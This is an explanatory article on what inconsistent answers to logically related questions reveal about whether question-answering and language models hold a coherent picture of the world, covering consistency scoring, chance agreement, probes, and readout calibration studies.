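# What inconsistent answers to logically related questions reveal about a model's picture of the world

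## How implied questions test a model, and why the result is ambiguous

A question answering model is a program, usually a neural network, that answers questions about a picture or a passage of text. Researchers mostly grade such models one question at a time, by comparing each answer with the answer people gave. *Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) argued that this leaves out whether the answers are consistent with one another. In one of its examples, a model correctly answers "1" to "How many birds?" about a photograph. The same model contradicts that answer by saying "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?".

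The model's answers alone do not show whether it has a wrong picture of the scene, a right one that it reports badly, several pictures, or none. Knowing how the test works and how a model arrives at an answer helps explain why.

The follow-up questions about the birds are implied questions, meaning that the answer to each follows logically from the answer to another question. Ribeiro and colleagues write this relation as (c, q, a) → (c, q′, a′). If a is the answer to question q in context c (the picture or passage), then a′ must be the answer to question q′ in the same context. The implication must hold whatever the picture or passage contains, so a person could infer a′ without seeing it.

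The paper's appendix uses a couch to illustrate its three kinds of implication for pictures. The original question is "What color is the couch?" and the answer is "blue". By logical equivalence, the answer to "Is the couch blue?" is "yes", since this is the same claim in another form. The answer to "Is there anything blue in the picture?" is also "yes", because something blue in the picture is a necessary condition for the couch being blue. By mutual exclusion, the answer to "Is the couch orange?" is "no", but this assumes that blue rules out other colors, and a couch can have two colors.

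Software wrote the implied questions by parsing each original question, rearranging it into yes/no form, and looking up rival answers in WordNet, a database of related words. For example, the answer "bathroom" led to "Is this a kitchen?". Some results are odd. One question about a cross on top of a clock tower produced "Is the area on the top of the clock tower?", with the answer "no". To check the implied questions, Ribeiro and colleagues showed a sample of 100 to paid online workers, who saw the original question and answer but not the picture, and could abstain. The workers answered 99% of the implied questions, and 97% of those answers were right. They answered only 13% of unrelated questions about the same pictures. Most of the implied answers therefore do follow from the original questions and answers.

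The test also works on language models that handle only text. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. A model called Macaw answered "yes" when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but "no" when asked whether a magpie has wings. Here, the first two answers together imply that the third should be "yes".

### Scoring consistency

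A score needs a rule for which implications count. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, count an implication only when the model has actually given the answer in its "if" part. Their measure is:

consistency = 1 − (violated implications ÷ applicable implications)

The bird answers can serve as a worked example, reading "Is there 1 bird?" as "exactly one".

| Implication | Model's answers | Result |
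|---|---|---|
| If "How many birds?" gets "1", "Is there 1 bird?" must get "yes" | "1", "no" | violated |
| If "How many birds?" gets "1", "Are there any birds?" must get "yes" | "1", "no" | violated |
| If "How many birds?" gets "1", "Are there 2 birds?" must get "no" | "1", "yes" | violated |
| If "Are there 2 birds?" gets "yes", "Is there 1 bird?" must get "no" | "yes", "no" | respected |
| If "Is there 1 bird?" gets "yes", "Are there any birds?" must get "yes" | "no", "no" | does not apply |

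Four implications apply and the model violates three, so its consistency is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. In formal logic, an if-then statement with a false "if" part counts as true. Scoring the last row that way would raise the result to 0.4 by giving the model credit for an answer it never gave.

The score also depends on which implications the tester includes. The tester could reasonably add that answering "yes" to two birds requires answering "yes" to any birds. The model violates that implication too, and its consistency drops to 0.2.

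The consistency score doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Suppose another model is shown the same image of one bird and answers "2" to the counting question, then "no" to one bird, "yes" to two and "yes" to any. Three of its four answers are false, but its consistency is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues used a narrower measure. They took only the questions a model had answered correctly and counted how often it also answered the implied questions correctly (none of their models averaged above 75%). If the first answer is true and the implication is valid, the consistent answer is also true. Their test would exclude the bird example because the model's first answer was wrong.

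### How a model produces an answer

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. The activations at any point are the model's internal state. The readout, which older papers call the answer head, is the last step and turns that state into an answer. Its form varies between designs and limits what a contradiction can mean.

The visual models in the 2019 study choose their answers from a fixed list. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017) describes one of these models, whose list holds the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data. One network turns the picture into a grid of features, and another turns the question into a vector. The model uses the question vector to decide how much weight to give each part of the picture. The readout then uses the weighted picture and the question to compute a probability for every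 answer on the list.

"Yes", "no", "1" and "2" are separate, common entries on such a list. In *VQA* (2015), the paper behind the dataset, "yes" makes up 22.8% of the answers about photographs, "no" 15.4%, "2" 3.2% and "1" 1.9%. The list doesn't link "1" to the "yes" that should go with it, so any link must have been built into the network's weights by training. The question also helps shape the state that reaches the readout, so the same photograph produces different activations for "How many birds?" and "Is there 1 bird?".

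Reading models of the same period answered questions by picking a span, meaning a stretch of words from the passage, so yes/no questions didn't suit them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore turned each question and answer into a statement and asked about a different part of it. One passage reports that Kublai's son Zhenjin died in 1285, before his father. A model answered "1285" to "When did Zhenjin die?" and "Kublai" to "Who died in 1285?". These answers contradict each other only because the passage says that Zhenjin died before Kublai.

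A language model continues text. At each step its readout gives a score to every word, or piece of a word, in its vocabulary, and the model writes one that scores highly. An experimenter who wants a yes or a no can let the model write freely, at the risk of a reply that contains neither, or can force the choice by comparing just two scores. Under forced choice a single number decides the matter. This is the margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write it as

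m = u · h

where h is the final internal state and u is the difference between the readout's weights for "yes" and its weights for "no". A positive margin produces "yes" and a negative one "no". The state h is a long list of numbers, and whatever it contains that does not affect this one product has no effect on the answer.

The yes-or-no answer loses still more information, because margins of 0.1 and 10 both become "yes". The AUC is a common measure of the information in the margin itself. It is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, two true statements might have margins of 5 and 3, and two false ones margins of 4 and 2. All four margins are positive, so the model answers "yes" every time and is right half the time, which is no better than chance. But the true statement has the higher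 margin in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

A model's internal state can also hold information that doesn't reach the margin. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the picture contains exactly one bird. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the probe has to be simple because a complicated one might work out the information itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Even a simple probe can mislead. The raw input may already hold the information in an easily readable form, in which case the probe's success doesn't show that the network worked anything out. Or the network may hold the information in one part of its state while the readout uses only another part.

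### How much agreement is worth

Matching answers to two equivalent questions don't show that a model drew both from the same internal source, because two unrelated processes will also agree most of the time if each is usually right.

Say that each of two equivalent yes/no questions gets a correct answer with probability p, and that the errors are independent. Both answers are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and two wrong answers to equivalent yes/no questions agree with each other too. So:

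P(agreement) = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose the answer to one yes/no question determines the answer to another, and a model answers each correctly with probability p. If the two answers are independent, they will be consistent with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.905 at p = 0.95. A model that is right 95% of the time on each question will therefore give consistent answers about 90% of the time, even if nothing inside the model connects them.

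Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, met the same problem when they compared image-recognition networks with human observers. Their formula allows for two different accuracies, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and they measure only the agreement beyond it, with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is complete. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa as the share of answers that one responder copies from the other, assuming that it produces the rest independently and that the two are equally accurate.

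If a model answers 1,000 pairs of equivalent questions with 95% accuracy on both the first and second questions, 905 pairs of answers would be expected to agree by chance. If 950 agree, kappa is 0.045 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47, as if the model had copied a little under half of its second answers from its first. For a model with 70% accuracy, the same 950 agreements would give a kappa of 0.88.

Only the shared mistakes indicate whether a model's two answers come from the same source. In the 95% case, the model is wrong on both questions in 25 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce two or three. For a model that never errs, kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero), and perfect agreement doesn't show whether the answers come from one source or two.

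Shared mistakes point to a common source, but the source need not be a picture of the scene. A model that answers "yes" to everything, tested on pairs whose shared true answer is "yes" half the time, would have 50% accuracy on both questions. Its mistakes would coincide exactly, giving a kappa of 1, because of its habit of answering "yes". A blurred photograph could also make two separate processes fail together. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, and point out that two different sorting algorithms always return the same sorted list.

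### Three arrangements behind the same bird answers

Many researchers hope to find that the common source is a world model, an internal representation of how things stand, structured so that a system can use it to answer many different questions. Melanie Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the term has no agreed definition. She describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that sorts models by the questions they can help to answer. The scale rises from a look-up table of memorized answers to a map, then an orrery (a mechanical solar system with moving parts), and finally a full simulator. Answering the bird questions requires only a map, which here is a record of what is in the photograph.

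Even the claim that a network has a map can mean different things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, a network has a map if somebody can decode the state of the world from its activations. The strong sense requires one coherent state instead of many local fragments. The network must also use that state to produce its output, and the state must carry over to new situations.

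An experimenter can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing the state and watching the output. Li and colleagues cite a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favorable. When researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. This is good evidence that the network uses the neuron, but it does not show that everything the network writes depends on a single state.

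If a model drew all its answers from a single internal state and read that state correctly, its answers would be consistent. The bird answers are therefore evidence that one or both of these conditions failed, at least for this photograph. They don't show which, and at least three internal arrangements would produce them.

The model may not represent the scene at all. It would then rely on surface correlations, which are regularities in the training data between the wording of questions and their answers. A model can use these without representing what a question is about. If "How many" was often answered with "1" in training, "Are there 2" with "yes" and "Is there 1" with "no", the model would repeat those answers here. Its correct answer of "1" would then be luck, because it would have made little use of the photograph.

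Alternatively, the network may have a single state that it reports badly. In that case, it registers exactly one bird, in a form that a probe could read, and "1" wins easily when the question asks for a number. The error arises when the network turns that state into "yes" or "no", and it must vary with the wording. A constant bias toward either word would shift every margin of "yes" over "no" by the same amount, leaving the true claims ahead of the false one, but here both true claims get "no" and the false one gets "yes". Suppose the state supports a margin of +1 for one bird, +2 for any birds and −2 for two birds, and the three wordings add −2, −3 and +3. The final margins are −1, −1 and +1, which give "no", "no" and "yes".

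The remaining arrangement has separate states for counting and for checking. The model that gave the bird answers has a component built only for counting, and Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018) explain why they added it in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*. Models like this one take a weighted average over the objects in a picture, with weights that sum to one. A single cat gets a weight of 1 and two identical cats get 0.5 each, so the average is the same in both cases and the number of cats is lost. The counting component uses the weights directly, discounts overlapping detections, and outputs a count. In such a network, the count could supply the answer to "How many birds?" while the averaged features supply the answers to yes/no questions. The design allows this split but doesn't guarantee it, because training determines which features the readout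 relies on for each question. Two states would not quite be enough for this photograph, though, because answering "yes" when asked if there are two birds also contradicts answering "no" when asked if there are any. Checking for a number and checking for presence would each need a separate state.

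## The view that inconsistent models learned surface correlations

The most sceptical explanation of the bird answers is that the model had no representation of the scene to answer from. The argument for it has four steps:

1. A model that held a coherent representation of the scene could answer the implied questions from it, just as it answered the original question.
2. Real models get many implied questions wrong, even when their original answer was right.
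3. So their right answers did not come from such a representation.
4. Something else produced them, most likely surface correlations in the training data.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite two such correlations from the VQA data. "Yes" is the right answer to 87% of questions that begin "Do you see a", and "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of those that begin "What sport is". A program could reach those accuracies on these questions without using the pictures. From their own results, they conclude that models "do not possess real comprehension of the concepts behind many of their correct predictions". Because they say "many" rather than "all", some correct answers may still depend on the picture.

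### The 2019 evaluation

The software that wrote the implied questions could produce at least one for 67.3% of the visual questions and 73.2% of the reading questions. For the visual questions, it produced an equivalent question in 56.8% of cases, a necessary condition in 50.2% and a mutual exclusion in 34.6%. The models' consistency on the remaining third of the visual questions is unknown.

Faulty implications can explain only a few points of any shortfall in a model's score. Workers recruited by Ribeiro and colleagues rated the implied questions about as grammatical and natural as the original ones, and the implied answers about as correct. Workers who answered the implied questions without seeing the picture or passage were right 97% of the time for both. They gave few answers to the unrelated questions, and those were right only 77% of the time for pictures and 50% for passages.

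The table gives the results for the three visual models, in percent. The first is the fixed-list model that Kazemi and Elqursh described, the second has the counting component, and the third is a bilinear attention network, another design from 2018.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Necessary condition | Equivalence | Mutual exclusion | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer | 61.5 | 90.2 | 76.6 | 42.3 | 72.7 |
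| Counting model | 65.2 | 92.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 75.0 |
| Bilinear attention network | 64.5 | 87.3 | 73.1 | 50.4 | 72.5 |

The four reading models averaged between 70.9% and 72.9% on consistency, under a lenient rule that accepted any overlap with the right span. More accurate models were not reliably more consistent. The bilinear attention network was three points more accurate than the first model but slightly less consistent.

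The averages are weaker evidence than they look. This measure counts only cases where the first answer was right, so a model whose answers were unconnected would score its ordinary accuracy on the implied questions. An average of 75% could come from such a model or from one that connects some of its answers and not others. The averages do rule out a model whose every answer faithfully reflects one correct representation, which would score close to 100%.

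The odd phrasing of some generated questions does not explain the inconsistency either. Ribeiro and colleagues also collected implied questions written by people, 3,277 about pictures and 1,027 about passages. The visual models scored between 72.3% and 73.8% on these, almost the same as on the generated questions, and the reading models scored slightly lower than they had on the generated ones. The human-written questions included negations, comparatives and spelled-out numbers, and every model was very inconsistent on the negations.

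### Failures where the training data is thin

The differences between kinds of question are more informative than the averages. All three visual models were least consistent on mutual exclusion questions, and they did much worse on one type of these than on the rest. When a model correctly answers a counting question with n, the software generates a follow-up question about whether there are n + 1. For example, if the model answers "1" to "How many birds?", the follow-up is "Are there 2 birds?" The three models were consistent on 35.3%, 22.4% and 32.2% of these questions, and the model with the counting component scored lowest.

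Random guessing would average 50% on yes/no questions. The model scored 22.4% on pictures it had just counted correctly, so something pushed it toward the wrong answer on most of them.

Ribeiro and colleagues trace this to the training data, where numbers appear in 12.3% of the answers but only 0.3% of the questions. The models therefore got plenty of practice at producing "2" but almost none at reading it. A model that has never learned to use the "2" in "Are there 2 birds?" treats the question as something like "Are there birds?" and answers "yes" when the picture has a bird in it.

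This is the best evidence for the view, because it predicts where failures will occur from a fact about the data, and a model that had learned what numbers mean would handle them equally well in questions and in answers. But a general lean toward "yes" would also produce low scores on questions whose right answer is "no". Ignoring the number also doesn't explain all of the bird answers, since the model should then have answered "yes" to "Is there 1 bird?" as well. Retraining on generated implications raised consistency, as the explanation predicts, but more training could equally have repaired a poor readout.

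The reading models show the same pattern, but more weakly. About 12% of their training questions ask for the direct object of a verb ("Who did Hayk defeat?"), while 53% ask for something in the subject. All four models were least consistent on direct objects, with scores of 65.9% to 69.3%. But they scored only 1.5 to 4.7 points higher on subjects, despite training on more than four times as many subject questions.

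In the same year, Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, grouped questions into sets about a single visual fact, such as the color of a cup. Software generated one collection of sets from labeled scenes, and people wrote a harder collection that draws on common sense, such as knowing that a vegetarian pizza has no pepperoni. A leading visual model of the time answered 70.3% of the software's questions correctly and 60.0% of the human ones, but it answered every question in a set correctly for only 36.25% of the software's sets and 26.13% of the human ones. Ray and colleagues call this perfect consistency, although it also requires the answers to be correct, so a model that called a white cup black in every answer would score zero on that set.

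Those percentages should be compared with what a model would score if its answers were independent of each other. The sets hold three or four questions on average. If such a model got each question right 70% of the time, it would get all of three right in about 34% of cases and all of four in about 24%. At 60% accuracy the figures are 22% and 13%. The model did somewhat better than that on both collections, but some pictures are easier than others, which would raise its score even without any internal connection between its answers. Very little in these results requires a shared representation to explain it.

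Further training on both collections raised perfect consistency on the software-generated sets to 54.68%, but the score on the human-written sets fell to 24.70%. What the model learned from the templates did not carry over to the same kind of inference phrased in people's own words.

These are all old models, but much better ones still fall back on what is usual. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows the normal number of some part, and the other shows an abnormal number, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number for the object shown.

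This bears on the third step of the argument because it shows models giving right answers for the wrong reason. Sonnet 5 was right about 96.9% of the normal pictures but only 47.5% of the altered ones, which suggests that it had answered many of the normal ones without counting. This shortcut differs from those of 2019. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, almost nothing changed, so the models were relying on the image of a parrot rather than the word. A consistency test might not expose this shortcut, because a model that recalls that rabbits have two ears can say "2", agree that there are two and deny that there are four without contradicting itself.

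### Equivalent stories about people

Another way to run the test on a language model is to tell it the same story twice with different objects. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) did this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want and use that to predict what they will do.

In the first setting, a character stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents, which may be false, and likes or dislikes each fruit. GPT-4o had to predict which container the character would open for every possible combination of contents, beliefs and tastes. In the second setting, the containers become two film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruits become action and romance. Every case in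 one setting has an exact counterpart in the other.

In the fruit setting, GPT-4o's predictions matched a rule-based model of human reasoning better than they matched any simplified version that left out beliefs, desires or costs. That result would pass a standard benchmark. In the film setting, the full model was still the best match, but the agreement was noticeably weaker. The probabilities GPT-4o gave to actions in the two settings correlated only moderately (r = 0.48). When it had to infer a mental state from an action, its answers about beliefs correlated well between the settings (r = 0.78), but its answers about desires hardly correlated at all (r = 0.18).

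A single theory of how minds work should apply whether or not the story is about fruit, so the result seems to come from patterns tied to particular kinds of story. But the two settings may be less equivalent than they appear. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a much greater inconvenience than taking fifty steps, so a model with one coherent theory could reasonably be surer of its prediction in one case than in the other.

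That objection does not apply to the last part of the study, which stayed within one setting at a time. There, Muchovej and colleagues had GPT-4o infer mental states from an action, then checked whether it would predict the same action when given those mental states. Often it did not. The study covers only one model, in a version from May 2024. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that newer models trained to reason before answering cope better with altered stories. The paper attributes this to the models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new way of reasoning about minds.

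### Different routes to the same street corner

Costs and tastes leave room for argument about what follows from what. A street map doesn't. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised tests for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model reads a sequence of moves and predicts the next one. It has recovered the world if, for every sequence s that leads to a state q,

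L_model(s) = L_true(q)

Here L_true(q) is the set of legal continuations from state q, and L_model(s) is the set of continuations the model accepts after history s, meaning that it gives every step a probability above some small threshold. A model must therefore treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state and tell them apart if they lead to different states. Vafa and colleagues call the first requirement compression and the second distinction.

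Checking whether the model's next move is legal would be simpler, but a model can do well on that test without keeping track of the game. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. That program would also pass the compression test, because it treats all histories alike, and would fail only the distinction test.

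Their main example is Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained language-model-style networks from scratch on taxi rides, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

Suppose a taxi can reach the opposite corner of a block by driving north and then east, or east and then north. The tester lets the model continue the first route, and it produces "east, east, north, stop" with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The tester then scores the same four steps after the second route and gets 0.4, 0.5, 0.006 and 0.9. The third step is now below the threshold of 0.01, so the model rejects the continuation it accepted after the first route, although the taxi is in the same place with the same destination. This is the same kind of inconsistency as answering "1" and then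 "no" about the same bird.

The distinction test compares the continuations a model accepts from two different corners. Some continuations are legal from the first corner but not from the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts from the first and rejects from the second. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts only from the first corner that are in fact legal there and illegal from the second.

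| Rides used for training | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, its share of valid rides fell from 99% to 6%. The model trained on random walks still completed 51% of its rides when they replaced 75% of its turns. They also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets.

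They found the same gap between skill and coherence in existing language models, using a puzzle about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings open, its answers about which further clues were possible usually differed between the two sets, giving it a compression score of 0.21.

A model that rarely slips can still get a compression score of 0.50, because the test is strict. The tester samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and the pair fails if any step in any continuation falls below the threshold. With 40 steps per continuation, that is 1,200 checks per pair. If slips were independent, a model that slipped once in about 1,700 steps would fail half of all pairs.

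### What the taxi models had learned

Part of the incoherence came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks for six passes over the random walks instead of one. A standard network reached a compression score of 0.65, and a network that also had to predict its own next internal state reached 0.71. With frequent random detours, the standard network completed 85% of rides and the other completed 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a network to predict several moves ahead also improves compression but slightly worsens distinction.

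A more serious challenge came from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which looked for the taxi's position in the activations of the original random-walk network. The researchers could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy and recover most of the streets between them. The network also used this map. When they edited its activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, it chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

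Beckmann and colleagues then returned to the compression test and inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed. In all 94, the network had placed both taxis at the correct, shared intersection. The errors arose later, during the continuations. In one experiment, they kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. When the destination was one to four moves away, the compression score was 0.983. When it was more than 60 moves away, the score was 0.167, although the network had still located both taxis correctly.

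The network fails because it stores the map's thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. Training almost never included rides that were still far from their goal after many moves. Late in such a ride, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can override it. The network may then choose a turn that would be legal only at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691, so the weakened signal accounts for a good part of the failures, but perhaps not all.

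In the other two networks, poor consistency did go with a poor map, as the sceptical view predicts. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained with simulated traffic. Vafa and colleagues, however, had reported that their probe found the right intersection in more than 90% of examples for these networks. The two teams decoded positions differently and counted different things, but it is unclear how much of the gap this explains. Even these networks had learned more than surface correlations, since both tracked the direction of the destination and used it to steer.

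### The step from answers to representations

The random-walk network is a counterexample to the first step of the argument because it had and used a coherent representation but still gave incoherent answers. The step holds only if every stage between the representation and the answer, including the readout, is faithful to the representation, which cannot be checked from the answers alone.

The same gap appears in the counting errors. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models' activations partly contained the evidence needed to count correctly, and that the models attended less to the relevant parts of the picture when they gave the usual number. Giving the usual number therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to register the unusual one.

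Consistent answers do not show how a model produces them either. When Vafa and colleagues tested networks that predict moves in the board game Othello, one trained on simulated games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell discusses research on a network trained on simulated games. A simple probe could read the board from the network's activations with 99.5% accuracy. Yet the network seemed to work out the board from many local rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and the two squares beside it are occupied. Some of the rules contradict one another, but together they are nearly always right. Mitchell calls this a bag of heuristics and suspects that language models rely on much larger ones. If so, a model that learned enough surface correlations could pass most consistency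 tests and fail only in unfamiliar situations.

Another approach, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up from Vafa's group, is to train a model repeatedly on small artificial data sets and examine how it generalizes to new cases. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics, for example, should tend to generalize in ways that obey Newton's laws. This reveals more than a single set of answers does, but it still infers the model's internal workings from its outputs.

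The 2019 evaluation shows that the counting model could not reliably use a number that appeared in a question. Because the evaluation examined only the model's answers, it does not establish whether the network had detected one bird when it answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?".

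## The view that the knowledge is present but badly reported

A network could register exactly one bird and still answer "no" to "Is there 1 bird?" if the error arose when it converted its internal state into an answer. On this view, a single internal state contains the right answer to every question, but the model sometimes reports it wrongly. Its contradictions would then be evidence of a reporting fault and would provide little evidence about its picture of the scene.

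If this view is right, researchers should be able to find the correct answer in the model's activations even when the model gives a wrong one. They should also be able to fix the model's answers by correcting only the readout, without teaching it anything about the subject.

### A model that always answers "yes"

Both predictions held in an experiment by Villuri and colleagues, who tested small language models on logic problems. Each model read a numbered list of premises and a conclusion, then had to answer in one word whether the conclusion followed. The experiment used each of 30 logical structures in 20 topics, for a total of 600 sets of premises. Each set appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning. Most changes reversed a negation. Some kept the same words but swapped their roles. For example, a conclusion about an application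 that builds and a module that passes its tests became one about a module that builds and an application that passes its tests.

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions and so was right exactly half the time. It also answered "yes" to another 503 false conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Its answers show no sign that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

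The model's activations do distinguish true conclusions from false ones. The researchers trained a probe on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964. Probes on the first few layers did little better than guessing, which suggests that the network computes the verdict instead of copying it from the input. On 73 false conclusions that used essentially the same words as the true ones, the AUC was still 0.897.

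More surprisingly, the margin (the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no") ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, with no probe or extra training. Most of the model's judgment about the conclusions was therefore still present at the last step, but the model answered "yes" every time because every margin was positive.

Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to diagnose models whose answers are no better than chance:

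| Regime | AUC of a probe | AUC of the margin | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | moving the threshold |
| Concealed | high | near 0.5 | access to the activations |
| Absent | low | low | neither |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model is mainly miscalibrated, but its final state also contains a little information about which conclusions are true that its answers don't reflect, since the probe's AUC is 0.076 higher than the margin's. The readout and the probe both combine the numbers in the final state using fixed weights, but the probe's weights separate true from false conclusions somewhat better. The average true conclusion scores 1.72 standard deviations above the average false one with the readout's weights, and 2.28 with the probe's.

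### The arithmetic of a misplaced threshold

The figure of 1.72 is enough to predict most of the other results. Suppose that the margins of true conclusions follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, that those of false conclusions follow another with the same spread, and that the two averages are 1.72 standard deviations apart. The margin of a random true conclusion then exceeds that of a random false one by 1.72 on average, with a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

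AUC = Φ(1.72 ÷ √2) = Φ(1.22) ≈ 0.89

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The best threshold is halfway between the two averages, 0.86 standard deviations from each:

accuracy at the best threshold = Φ(0.86) ≈ 0.81

The model's actual threshold is zero, which is nowhere near halfway. The average margin is 4.6 standard deviations above it, and this distance is the threshold offset. The false conclusions average 0.86 less than that, or 3.74 standard deviations above zero. Only about one false conclusion in 11,000 would get a negative margin, and the test contained 600. (If the 4.6 refers to the spread of all the margins together, which is wider than the spread within each group, the chance is smaller still.)

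To correct the model's answers, Villuri and colleagues subtracted one number from every margin. They chose the number using 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, again rotating which structure they held out. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, as expected from the arithmetic. They also reached 81.0% without using any right answers. They knew that half the conclusions were true, so they answered "yes" to the half with the higher margins.

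Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The threshold offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%, but the AUC of the margin barely moved, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mostly recentered margins that already ranked the conclusions well. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could achieve that, so the reasoning must have done more than improve the threshold.

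### Offsets that change with the wording

A constant lean toward "yes" cannot explain the bird answers, so the offset would have to depend on how the question is asked, and there is good evidence that it can. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings of the prompt, four pairs of answer words and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations. In the 90 configurations where the answer words had meanings that suited the verdict, as "yes" and "no" do, accuracy fell steadily as the threshold offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), and every model was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. The AUC of each model's margin varied far less than its accuracy, so rewording the prompt mostly moved the threshold rather than changing the ranking.

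A correction fitted to one phrasing also only partly transferred to others. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) found a related problem in classifiers trained on activations to detect whether a short scenario contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The classifiers ranked scenarios well, but a threshold that suited some scenarios did not always suit new ones.

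The remaining 30 configurations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03, far worse than guessing. Reversing every answer would have produced an AUC of 0.97, so the model had separated the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the verdicts to the wrong letters. Moving the threshold cannot fix a reversal, so accuracy stayed at about 50% after that correction.

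Larger models had different reporting problems. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 94.3% of the time when the researchers compared only its scores for "yes" and "no". Its accuracy fell to 84.8% when it wrote freely, mostly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word.

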